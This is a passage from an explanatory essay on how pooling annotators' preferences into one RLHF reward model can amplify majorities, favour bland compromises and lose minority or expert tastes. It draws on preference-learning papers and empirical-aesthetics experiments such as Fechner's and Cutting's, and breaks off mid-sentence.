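# What empirical aesthetics implies for pooling human preferences into one reward

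## How human ratings become a reward, and what empirical aesthetics measures

Many AI systems that make pictures and text learn partly from human judgments of taste. Developers show people several outputs for the same request, record which ones they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then use its score to guide the original system or filter its outputs. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the nineteenth century in empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of what people like and find beautiful.

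Suppose a thousand people compare pairs of pictures. On one pair, 700 choose the left picture and 300 choose the right. A developer who wants one score per picture has to turn that split into two scores that apply to everyone, including the 300 who chose the right one. Does this way of pooling systematically give too little weight to the tastes of trained judges and minorities?

### From comparisons to a score

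Annotators are people whom developers pay or ask to rate or compare outputs so that a model can learn from the answers. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how one set of these answers was collected. The team took 10,000 prompts that real users had typed into an image generator and gathered four to nine generated pictures for each. Annotators from an annotation company scored every picture from 1 to 7 on three scales, then sorted the pictures into five slots from best to worst, with at most two pictures per slot. Each ranking gives several compared pairs; four pictures ranked without ties give six. After two months the team had valid answers for 8,878 prompts and 136,892 compared pairs.

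Screening removed some disagreement from the data before any model was trained on it. Applicants for the annotation work took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other annotators. Such a test screens out careless people, but it may also screen out careful people with unusual preferences, since a low agreement score doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

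Text goes through the same steps. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two goldfish poems written by a language model, each eight lines of rhymed couplets. In one, every line begins with the letter g, because the prompt asked for sentences that start that way. Lambert uses the pair to show how developers can build training data automatically from a rule that one poem follows and the other breaks, and remarks in passing that the poem that breaks the rule is also weaker. An annotator who saw only a request for a short goldfish poem might agree, or might find the repeated g's laboured.

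Annotators often record this kind of choice on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for one poem, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, while developers who want to rule out ties can use eight points. Developers then commonly reduce the answer to a binary label, with one poem "chosen" and the other "rejected", so weak and strong preferences count the same. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so a chosen poem isn't necessarily good.

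To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each output receives a number r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Solving for the scores gives a simpler statement, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between the two scores:

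ln(P / (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B.

For the pair that split 700 to 300, P is 0.7 and the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% win rate gives about 2.2. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Xu and colleagues give an example of four pictures for a prompt about an ocean with clouds and birds, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The formula gives the top picture a win rate of about 57% against the second and about 93% against the last.

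Gaps also add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, and the formula implies that A beats C about 84% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Developers can therefore place thousands of outputs on one scale by comparing only a small share of the possible pairs.

In practice the scores come from a neural network, since the developer needs them for outputs that no annotator has seen. The developer starts from a model that can already process text, or text and pictures together, and fits it with a new final part that produces a single number. Training then lowers a penalty, or loss, over all recorded choices. For each choice the loss is

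−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))),

which is small when the chosen output already scores well above the rejected one. With the thousand people and their single pair, equal scores give an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 does worse, at 0.73, because the 300 contrary choices become expensive. The minimum, 0.61, lies at a gap of 0.85, exactly where the predicted win rate is 70%.

This loss uses the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, but not the annotator's identity. The result is a pooled reward, which gives each output a single score learned from all annotators' judgments together.

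Two different crowds can therefore produce the same gap. In a wavering crowd, each of the thousand people has a 70% chance of picking the left picture and might pick differently tomorrow. In a divided crowd, 700 people would pick the left picture every time and 300 would pick the right one every time. The formula returns 0.85 for both, even though the 300 votes for the right picture are noise in the wavering crowd but reflect a consistent preference in the divided one.

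People have long disputed which reading to adopt. In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall trace the dispute through research on automatic photo assessment, where early researchers treated the average of many people's ratings as the truth about a photograph and the variation as noise. Goree and colleagues liken this to Immanuel Kant's view that people who set aside their private interests would agree about beauty. Feminist philosophers replied that standards of taste presented as universal reflected the outlook of the people who set them. If so, the average fits some viewers better than others.

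### What developers do with the score

A developer can use a reward model without changing the generator. Xu and colleagues had generators make 64 pictures for a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This kind of selection turns a narrow preference into an absolute one. It always picks the ocean picture that scored 0.6 over the one that scored 0.3, although the formula implies that about 43% of choices would favor the lower-scoring picture.

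The score can also filter training data. In one method that Xu and colleagues replicated, developers collect the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures, add "Weird image." to the prompts of the low-scoring ones, and train the generator further on both groups. The generator thus learns to associate that phrase with the kind of pictures that score low.

The most direct use of a reward model is to train the generator to score highly. For language models, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving away from the model it started as. Developers set the strength of this penalty with a parameter, β, and lowering it lets the model change more freely to raise its score.

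Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. They do not supply the probability of a finished picture, which the usual RLHF algorithms require. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped the process at a random late step, predicted the finished picture from there, scored it, and adjusted the generator directly to raise the score. They chose late steps because the scores of good and bad pictures became distinguishable only after about 30 of the 40 steps.

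Comparisons also come from people other than paid annotators. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes a web application whose visitors pick the better of two generated images. Lambert notes that commercial image services show several pictures for each request and train on the one the customer selects.

### Empirical aesthetics and its measures

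Gustav Fechner, a German physicist who became one of the first experimental psychologists, set out the programme of empirical aesthetics in *Vorschule der Aesthetik* (1876). He proposed to work "from below", by collecting individual responses and looking for regularities in them. Philosophers had worked "from above", starting with general laws of beauty and deducing from them what a person ought to feel.

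Five years earlier, Fechner had attempted something close to a modern preference collection. The organisers of an exhibition in Dresden had hung two versions of a Madonna by Hans Holbein the Younger side by side, one from Dresden and the other from a collection in Darmstadt, and Fechner put out a guestbook where visitors could write their verdict. Bader (2018), in *The Holbein exhibition of 1871*, writes that many consider it the first museum visitor survey, though it may not have brought the results Fechner expected.

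The professionals also disagreed. A group of mostly young art historians declared the Darmstadt picture the original and the Dresden picture a free copy. Older and better established artists answered that only Holbein could have painted the Dresden picture, because it had better proportions and more beautiful portraits. The historians were right about the authorship; the Dresden Madonna is a copy by Bartholomäus Sarburgh. But that did not make the Darmstadt picture more beautiful than the Dresden one, which admirers kept calling a wonder of a copy.

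In Fechner's best-known experiment, people chose their favourite rectangle from several with different proportions. He suspected that they were responding partly to its likeness to envelopes and books. He separated direct factors in aesthetic response, such as symmetry and colour combination, from associative factors. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* (2024) explains that associative factors depend on what the viewer has learned.

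The field shrank in the early twentieth century, when behaviourist psychologists shunned the study of inner states. Daniel Berlyne revived it in the 1960s and 1970s with experiments on complexity and novelty. He explained pleasure by the level of arousal an object causes, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, researchers have since mostly abandoned that explanation. Later theorists put more weight on processing fluency, which is how easily a mind takes in an object. Researchers added brain imaging from about 2000.

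Participants usually choose between two objects, rank a set, or rate objects one at a time on a numbered scale. Some researchers also record eye movements, facial muscle activity or blood flow in the brain. Goree and colleagues found in a pilot that people had no common reference point for what separates an 8 out of 10 from a 6, so the researchers switched to paired comparisons. They also let participants answer that they enjoyed both pictures, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. An interface that forces a choice records a preference in all three cases.

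To measure how much of a rating is stable, psychologists ask the same person to rate the same picture again. In Xu and colleagues' procedure, an inspector instead checked each answer and had someone else redo the invalid ones. This brings answers into line with written criteria but doesn't measure how consistent each person is.

### Four questions that raters may be answering

Raters who answer "Do you like it?" are reporting on themselves. "Is it beautiful?" is about the object, and according to Kant, a person who answers yes expects others to agree. "Is it interesting?" is about whether the object holds attention, which an ugly picture can also do well. To answer "Is it good of its kind?", raters must compare the object with a standard, so they need to be familiar with that kind of object.

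The answers to these questions can differ for the same work. A reader may judge the goldfish poem with all the g's a neat solution to its constraint and still like the other poem more. A viewer may find a photograph beautiful but lose interest after two seconds. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ratings of pleasure, liking and beauty are so similar that researchers can hardly tell them apart in data. This finding does not extend to ratings of interest or of how good something is of its kind.

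Researchers who collect ratings have not chosen among these questions very consistently. Goree and colleagues asked participants which image they "enjoy more". The team that first collected ratings for the same photographs asked people to rate each one "w.r.t its aesthetic". Others have asked how interesting, pleasing or harmonious a picture is. Goree and colleagues preferred "enjoy" because "aesthetic" is so ambiguous, but they concede that the two wordings may measure different qualities.

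Annotator instructions often combine several questions into one. The handbook reprinted in *ImageReward* uses a single overall score from 1 to 7 for both how good the picture is for its prompt and how happy the annotator would be to receive it. Its fidelity scale is meant to register errors, but it runs from obvious mistakes that spoil the picture's beauty to "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures", so an accurate drawing of an ugly thing has no clear place on it. The handbook also gives a person eating noodles by hand as an example of an error, though this concerns table manners rather than anatomy.

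Such rules can put a genre like horror at a disadvantage. Some prompts called for frightening scenes, such as a monster peering out of a dark cave. The handbook counts any picture that causes psychological discomfort as harmful and says that harmlessness usually outweighs a close match to the prompt. An annotator who follows it may have to rank the most frightening monster, perhaps the best of its kind, below a tamer one. The software rejected any ranking that conflicted with the earlier scores, so annotators could not restore their own order at the last stage.

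### Experts, lay raters and minority tastes

Xu and colleagues call their annotators experts because they were trained in the annotation rules. In the study of taste, an expert is someone with formal training or long practice in the art being judged, and a lay rater is someone without either. Studies draw the line between the two differently. The Holbein affair shows why the criterion matters, because historians and painters both had a claim to expertise, acquired in different ways, and they reached opposite verdicts. Expertise is also specific to an art, so a photographer with thirty years' practice may be a lay rater of poems.

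By this definition, the annotators for *ImageReward* need not have been experts. Nearly 96% had at least a college-level education, but Xu and colleagues report nothing about training in art. Many prompts named Western artists and styles. Annotators who did not recognise them were told to look up sample pictures or, if their unfamiliarity seemed not to affect the scoring, to judge the image as a whole. An annotator who doesn't know a style can still say whether they like a picture, but is poorly placed to judge whether it is a good example of that style.

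A minority taste is a stable preference pattern held by fewer than half of the relevant people, whether or not they are experts. The 300 in the divided crowd hold a minority taste, but the 300 contrary votes in the wavering crowd don't reflect one, because they would come from different people on another day. The relevant people need to be specified each time, because a taste that most people share in one country can be a minority taste among annotators recruited in another. Experts are few, so a preference peculiar to them is a minority taste in almost any general pool, but most people who hold minority tastes may have no training.

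Developers sometimes treat catering to such tastes as a fault. Xu and colleagues list "deviating from the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" among the problems with image generators that a reward model should help correct. By that criterion, a picture that suits the 300 but not the 700 is defective.

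## What pooling does to tastes that differ: the formal results

The 300 people in the divided crowd can lose out in at least four ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A reward model learns from the wrong mixture of people when a group is rarer among annotators than among users. Suppose 30% of an image generator's users prefer complex pictures but only 10% of its annotators do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, who come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. A developer who knows which annotators belong to the rare group can recruit more of them or give their votes more weight. In the picture example,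 counting each of their votes about 3.9 times would raise their share of the total to 30%.

A minority's share of the outputs may fall below its share of the votes. This amplification of the majority can happen even if the annotators represent the users perfectly and the reward model accurately records the split in their preferences.

A developer may also discard a group's votes as mere disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems keep only the majority's answer on each pair before fitting the reward model. If 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, the majority of a random panel of three will choose A about 78% of the time, and the majority of all hundred will choose A every time. Screening tests like the one for *ImageReward* may remove the people who choose B before this step.

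Finally, all annotators may share a bias. Suppose everyone is ten percentage points more likely to choose a familiar-looking picture than they would be after living with it for a month. Reweighting the groups can't remove those ten points, because they are in every group's win rate and therefore in any weighted average. A general preference for typical outputs, which researchers have looked for in preference data, could be a bias of this kind. But calling it a bias requires some standard other than the ratings, such as the choice people make a month later.

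### From 70% of the votes to nearly all of the outputs

Amplification follows from the mathematics of RLHF. Take the 70 annotators who always choose A and the 30 who always choose B. Their split gives the same gap as before, r_A − r_B = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. RLHF then looks for the output probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where y runs over the possible outputs and π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the starting model. The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved.

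Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, include a short proof of the solution. Dividing by β and writing r/β as ln e^(r/β) lets the terms combine into

Σ π(y) [ln(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) − ln π(y)].

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. These π* values add up to one, so they are a proper set of probabilities. The expression becomes

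ln Z − Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y)).

Z doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two are equal. The best π is therefore π* itself, which is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). For two outputs this gives

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × (7/3)^(1/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, everything depends on β:

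| β | Odds of A to B | Share of outputs that are B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 to 1 | 39.6% |
| 1 | 2.33 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.44 to 1 | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | about 4,784 to 1 | 0.02% |

At β = 1 the outputs match the votes. A stronger penalty gives the minority more than its share of the votes, and a weaker one gives it less. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an 80% majority takes 99.9999% of the outputs at β = 0.1. A 51 to 49 split becomes only about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, but 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

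Reweighting the annotators doesn't solve this. In the picture example, a developer could restore the people who prefer complex pictures to 30% of the votes and still train a generator that produces the kind of picture they prefer once in 4,785 outputs.

However, a generator that mirrors the votes can please fewer users than one that always shows the majority's favorite. If each person sees one output, always showing A pleases the 70% who prefer it. Showing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time pleases only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Mirroring does better if people see four outputs and need only one that they like. Four independent draws at 70/30 please about 92% of people, while four versions of A still please only 70%. Amplification therefore does the most harm where users choose from several outputs, as they do on many commercial image services.

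### Preference collapse and its causes

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their main argument concerns the starting model rather than a low β. If β = 1 but the starting model produces B 99 times for every A, the formula gives A only 2.3% of the outputs, even though a 70% majority of annotators prefers it.

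Such lopsided starting odds seem to be common in text. When the team generated random pairs of answers with two small open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word parts, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

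An appendix to the same paper shows that at a low β of 0.1, an output with more than 70% of the votes ends up with over 99% of the probability. Xiao and colleagues caution that the exponent acts on the learned gap between scores, and reward models often get the size of that gap wrong, so β may partly serve to correct the scale. If a reward model had shrunk every gap to a tenth of its proper size, β = 0.1 would give back exactly 70/30. Developers also often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, which leaves it closer to its starting point. The figure of 4,784 to 1 is therefore the ratio training moves toward if the scores are accurate, not a measurement of any generator.

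Later researchers have kept the formula but disagreed about the cause. Slocum and colleagues prove the two-output result for RLHF and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, and they blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The formula partly supports this second explanation, because the penalty vanishes as β approaches zero, and A then receives all the probability.

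Slocum and colleagues object that the KL penalty uses a single coefficient, β, to set the strength of two terms, one that favours variety and one that favours staying close to the starting model. A developer who lowers β so that the model can unlearn its starting habits therefore also gives up variety. In one of their demonstrations, a DPO-trained model asked to write two-sentence stories about a doctor kept returning to the same name and family relationship.

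Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a term that favours variety alone, which makes the optimal model match the votes. The unmodified method sometimes produced gibberish, such as an answer repeating the word "thank" over and over. A modified version reduced the mismatch between the language models and their reward models by 29% to 41%. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) then proved that a broad family of methods, which train a model through a game between competing versions of it, cannot match the votes exactly if the game's payoff varies smoothly with the votes.

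*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also cautions that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses used as the target. In the example of A and B, a starting model that favoured B by about 2,050 to 1 would cancel the amplification at β = 0.1, leaving the optimum at 70/30.

Amplification can also be useful. In a wavering crowd, the 30% of votes for B are mistakes or passing moods, and a model that ignores them gives people what they more reliably want. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dialogue dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they report that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. Their method worked best when it stopped short of matching the votes. But they point out that some random variation is worth keeping. People who don't care which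 of two synonyms a writer uses will split about evenly, but a model that always picks the same one soon sounds repetitive.

### When nobody's favourite wins

With three or more outputs, pooling can also favour a compromise. In an invented example, two groups rate a simple, a medium and a complex picture, and we assume that a 9 from one person means as much as a 9 from another.

| Picture | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, equal groups | Average, group 1 twice as large |
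|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 1 | 5 | 6.33 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Complex | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3.67 |

When the groups are equal in size, the medium picture wins although nobody likes it best. Everyone gets a 6, while a generator given each person's group could give everyone a 9. When group 1 is twice as large as group 2, the simple picture wins and group 2 gets a 1. The simple picture wins once group 1 exceeds 62.5% of the annotators, so a modest change in recruitment can move group 2 from a tolerable picture to one it dislikes.

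Most reward models learn from choices instead of ratings, and the same people can produce a different winner when they choose than when they rate. If everyone votes for the picture they rate higher, two equal groups split every pair 50 to 50, and all three pictures tie. If group 1 makes up 60% of the annotators, the medium picture still has the highest average rating, at 6 to the simple picture's 5.8. But the simple picture beats each of its rivals 60 to 40 in the votes, so the pooled reward ranks it first.

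The medium picture regains its lead among equal-sized groups if people choose with some noise. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with their own ratings as the scores, Group 1 rates medium three points below simple and picks it over simple about 5% of the time. Group 2 rates medium five points above simple and picks it 99% of the time. Across both groups, medium beats simple 52% of the time, and it beats complex by the same margin. RLHF can turn this small lead into a large one. If all three pictures start out equally likely, medium makes up 53% of the outputs at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.01.

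### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the analysis of hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying or the day of the week. They proved that a pooled reward ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. For a reward model, an output's Borda count is its average win rate against the other outputs.

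Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that an output that wins more often on average must have a higher score. When the training loss is as low as possible, changing any single score cannot improve the fit, so each output's predicted average win rate must equal its average win rate in the data. The result follows because the predicted average rises with the output's score. Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, had already found this equality, but they assumed that people's choices followed the formula. The hidden-context version doesn't require that assumption, so it also applies when people's tastes differ.

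The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. (A small penalty on large scores ensures a unique solution.) Real reward models break the last condition, because one network scores every output, and adjusting it to fit one pair also changes the scores of many others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and co-authors that a simple reward model with this restriction can even rank B above A when every annotator prefers A. Borda count is therefore an idealised description of pooling.

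Borda count doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. The pooled reward therefore ranks red first, though a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. Red comes out ahead because the majority ranks it second, while the minority ranks blue last.

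The result also depends on what else annotators see. Without green, blue beats red 3 to 2. With a second, almost identical green, red's average win rate rises from 70% to 80% and blue's stays at 60%. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, which matters because generators tend to produce many variants of the same idea. They also cite the classic criticism that Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This may be the most relevant of the formal results for taste, since a distinctive style can have many admirers but a mediocre average win rate.

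Sometimes no ranking fits the majority votes. Suppose three equal groups rank the pictures simple-medium-complex, medium-complex-simple and complex-simple-medium. Simple then beats medium, medium beats complex and complex beats simple, each by two to one. The pooled reward gives all three the same score, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if their preferences can take any form. It also cites a more favourable 2025 result by Xiao and co-authors, that RLHF is consistent with pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But the data then don't show how people divide on any one pair.

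### What comparisons leave out

A vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so in the three-picture example, group 1 would cast the same votes if its ratings were 9, 8 and 7 instead of 9, 6 and 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count in effect replaces each person's rating of an output with the output's rank among those that person could have seen, which typically shrinks the influence of very high and very low ratings.

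Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, because people waver more over small differences. But the win rate soon levels off as the differences grow. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rating gap of three points gives a win rate of 95%, and a gap of eight points gives 99.97%. Suppose 20% of people prefer A by eight points and 80% prefer B by half a point. A then wins about half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although its average rating is 1.2 points higher than B's.

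Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average rating, even with unlimited answers. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more. Low-income students' strong interest in the Pell Grant seems to deserve extra weight, but a system that favored whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

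Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly the missing information can be. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, that these utilities are comparable between users, and that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own utilities. A number s sets how closely choices follow utilities, so that

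P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(u(x) − u(y)))).

(The paper writes β for s, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the best achievable average.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)), however many users take part. This limit is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. It rises with s because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

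The proof uses a small group with an intense taste. In an example with s = 5, about 2.5% of users give one special picture a utility of 1 and every other picture 0, while the rest give the special picture 0 and every other picture 0.01. Votes on every pair then split 50 to 50, so they don't show which picture is special, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. Asking each person for more comparisons could help, but only if the method keeps track of who gave which answers, and a pooled reward doesn't.

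Standard RLHF can do worse than the limit. Without a KL penalty, it picks the Borda winner, whose distortion can reach about s when s is large but never exceeds the square of the limit, which is 6.4 for s = 5. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with s when the model must stay close to its starting point. In these cases, annotators mostly compare outputs A and B with a popular output C, which the starting model almost never produces. The scores of A and B therefore depend on how they fare against C. A tiny group's enthusiasm for B can lift its score above A's, so the trained model produces B even though most users prefer A.

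*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and the outputs that the starting model produces. Without the mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards grows only in proportion to s, the best possible rate. The worst results of 2025 therefore depend on how developers choose the pairs to compare, and they don't show that RLHF generally fails when tastes differ.

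Low distortion also doesn't protect minorities, because it concerns the average user. If the 70 people who choose A and the 30 who choose B care equally, a generator that always produces A has a distortion of 1, the best possible score, even though the 30 never get B. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate distortion separately for each group. Using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, they tested a method that takes a user's group memberships into account. In the worst-off group, its distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that served everyone from the same mixture of coffees.

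### When pooling does no harm

Pooling does little harm when people want the same thing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly all members of a group share a favourite, and the model is allowed to produce it, the group's distortion under their method approaches 1, even if the members disagree about how to rank everything else.

Pooling can also work when people's tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled reward ranks outputs by their average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent from one output to the next and follow the same distribution for every output. For pictures, this means that a person's liking one picture more than average does not predict whether they will like another more than average, and that tastes vary as much for one kind of picture as for another.

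The invented ratings violate both conditions. Viewers' ratings differ from the average by four points for the simple and complex pictures and by zero for the medium one, and anyone who rates the simple picture above its average rates the complex one below its average. If real viewers divide this way over complexity or novelty, a pooled reward may rank pictures differently from the viewers' average liking.

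## Experiments on ease of processing, familiarity, complexity and novelty

In laboratory experiments, people tend to like pictures that are easy to process, even when the ease comes from something other than the picture. This general liking could shift all annotators' ratings in the same direction. But people also disagree about how complex a picture should be, which could divide annotators much like the two groups in the invented ratings.

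### Why easy pictures look better

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) argues that the more easily people can process an object, the more beautiful they find it. The paper defines beauty as a pleasure that people feel without reasoning and attribute to the object. It distinguishes beauty from aesthetic value, since a work of modern art can have value without giving anyone this pleasure.

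Symmetry and strong contrast between a figure and its background make an object easier to process. An object can also be easy to process because of what the viewer has already seen. In one experiment, participants studied several variations on a prototype dot pattern. When they later saw the prototype itself, they preferred it to other new patterns and wrongly believed they had seen it before. Reber and colleagues use results like this to explain why people often prefer typical faces, birds and watches to unusual ones.

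The theory then holds that ease feels good, perhaps because it signals that the viewer is close to recognising the object, or that the object is familiar and therefore unlikely to be dangerous. Winkielman and Cacioppo tested whether ease feels good by recording electrical activity in people's faces. Easier pictures produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, well before participants gave a rating. The muscle used for frowning did not respond.

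People mistake the good feeling that comes from easy processing for a reaction to the object. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed participants a word before each picture. The word either matched the picture ("dog" before a dog), was related to it ("key" before a lock) or was unrelated ("snow" before a desk). Participants liked pictures most after matching words and least after unrelated ones, although the words changed only how easy the pictures were to process.

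The effect can disappear when people have another explanation for the pleasant feeling. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers played background music and told some participants that it might affect how they felt about the pictures. These participants no longer preferred the pictures that followed related words. The researchers told others that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and their preference remained. People seem to rely on the pleasant feeling rather than on the ease itself.

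Reber and Schwarz also tested whether people like the features that make objects easy to see for their own sake. They showed people circles with high or low contrast for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. People preferred the high-contrast circles only when the circles appeared briefly. The preference was gone at ten seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. If people liked contrast for its own sake, they should have preferred the high-contrast circles at every duration.

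Reber and colleagues suggest that people ignore the feeling of ease when it comes from something irrelevant, such as repetition, but keep relying on it when it comes from the object's own symmetry or typicality. They note that this idea still needed testing. If it is right, an annotator who knows that typical pictures are easier to process will probably still like them more.

A single line should be easier to process than a pattern of lines, so by this theory people should prefer it, but they commonly prefer the pattern. Reber and colleagues reply that a complex object may be more meaningful, that viewers enjoy the surprise when something they expected to be hard turns out to be easy, and that people recognise some complex shapes faster than simple ones. Each reply is plausible, but together they could explain almost any result unless researchers measure ease separately from liking, as Reber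 and colleagues say they should. The evidence is also limited because many of the experiments used circles, dot patterns or drawings of everyday objects, which cause only mild pleasure.

### Familiar paintings

Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more simply because one has encountered it repeatedly. Cutting (2003) looked for it in people's taste for Impressionist paintings. He took 66 works that Gustave Caillebotte had collected or painted and matched each with another work by its artist, similar in style, date and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each one, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for 20 months. They found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, while a few works appeared only twice.

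Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 students for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked best. They chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, and students who had taken an art history course did so at the same rate. The preference grew with the difference in the logarithms of the two counts (r = 0.54). Yet the students said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. According to fluency theory, they could not discount their familiarity with the pictures because they were unaware of it.

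The students could have been responding to quality if books reproduce the better pictures more often. Cutting doubted this and tried to test it with children aged six to nine, who had seen little art. They chose the more reproduced picture about 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. This result fits mere exposure but doesn't rule out quality, because the children may have missed qualities that adults notice. Their preferences were unrelated to the adults' and seemed to favour bright colours.

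A classroom experiment gives better evidence. Over 21 lectures, Cutting showed students images from 51 of the pairs, each for about two seconds and without comment. The less reproduced picture in each pair appeared four times and the more reproduced one once. At a later lecture, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the more reproduced one 48% of the time, down from 57% for the same pairs in the first experiment. Its share fell in 41 of the 51 pairs.

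The experiment compares two different classes, two years apart, but the students had similar backgrounds and the shift was consistent. A few seconds of exposure, spread over weeks, seem to have moved choices by about nine percentage points. Cutting also proposes that exposure alone, inside and outside the classroom, explains the preferences. The experiment can't establish this, as he partly concedes, because students could be responding to both exposure and quality.

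Typicality doesn't seem to explain the preferences either. Cutting had 21 students, six of whom had taken part in his earlier experiments, rate how representative each image was of Impressionism. These ratings predicted neither how often people chose a picture nor how often books reproduced it, so a familiar painting can be atypical of Impressionism.

### Repeated viewing of bad paintings

All of Cutting's pictures were by celebrated artists, so his experiments could not show what exposure does to bad art. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran studied this using landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as examples of good art and landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing, sentimental scenes, as bad art. According to *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* (2013), their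 experiment followed the basic pattern of Cutting's and ended with two groups rating how much they liked every painting.

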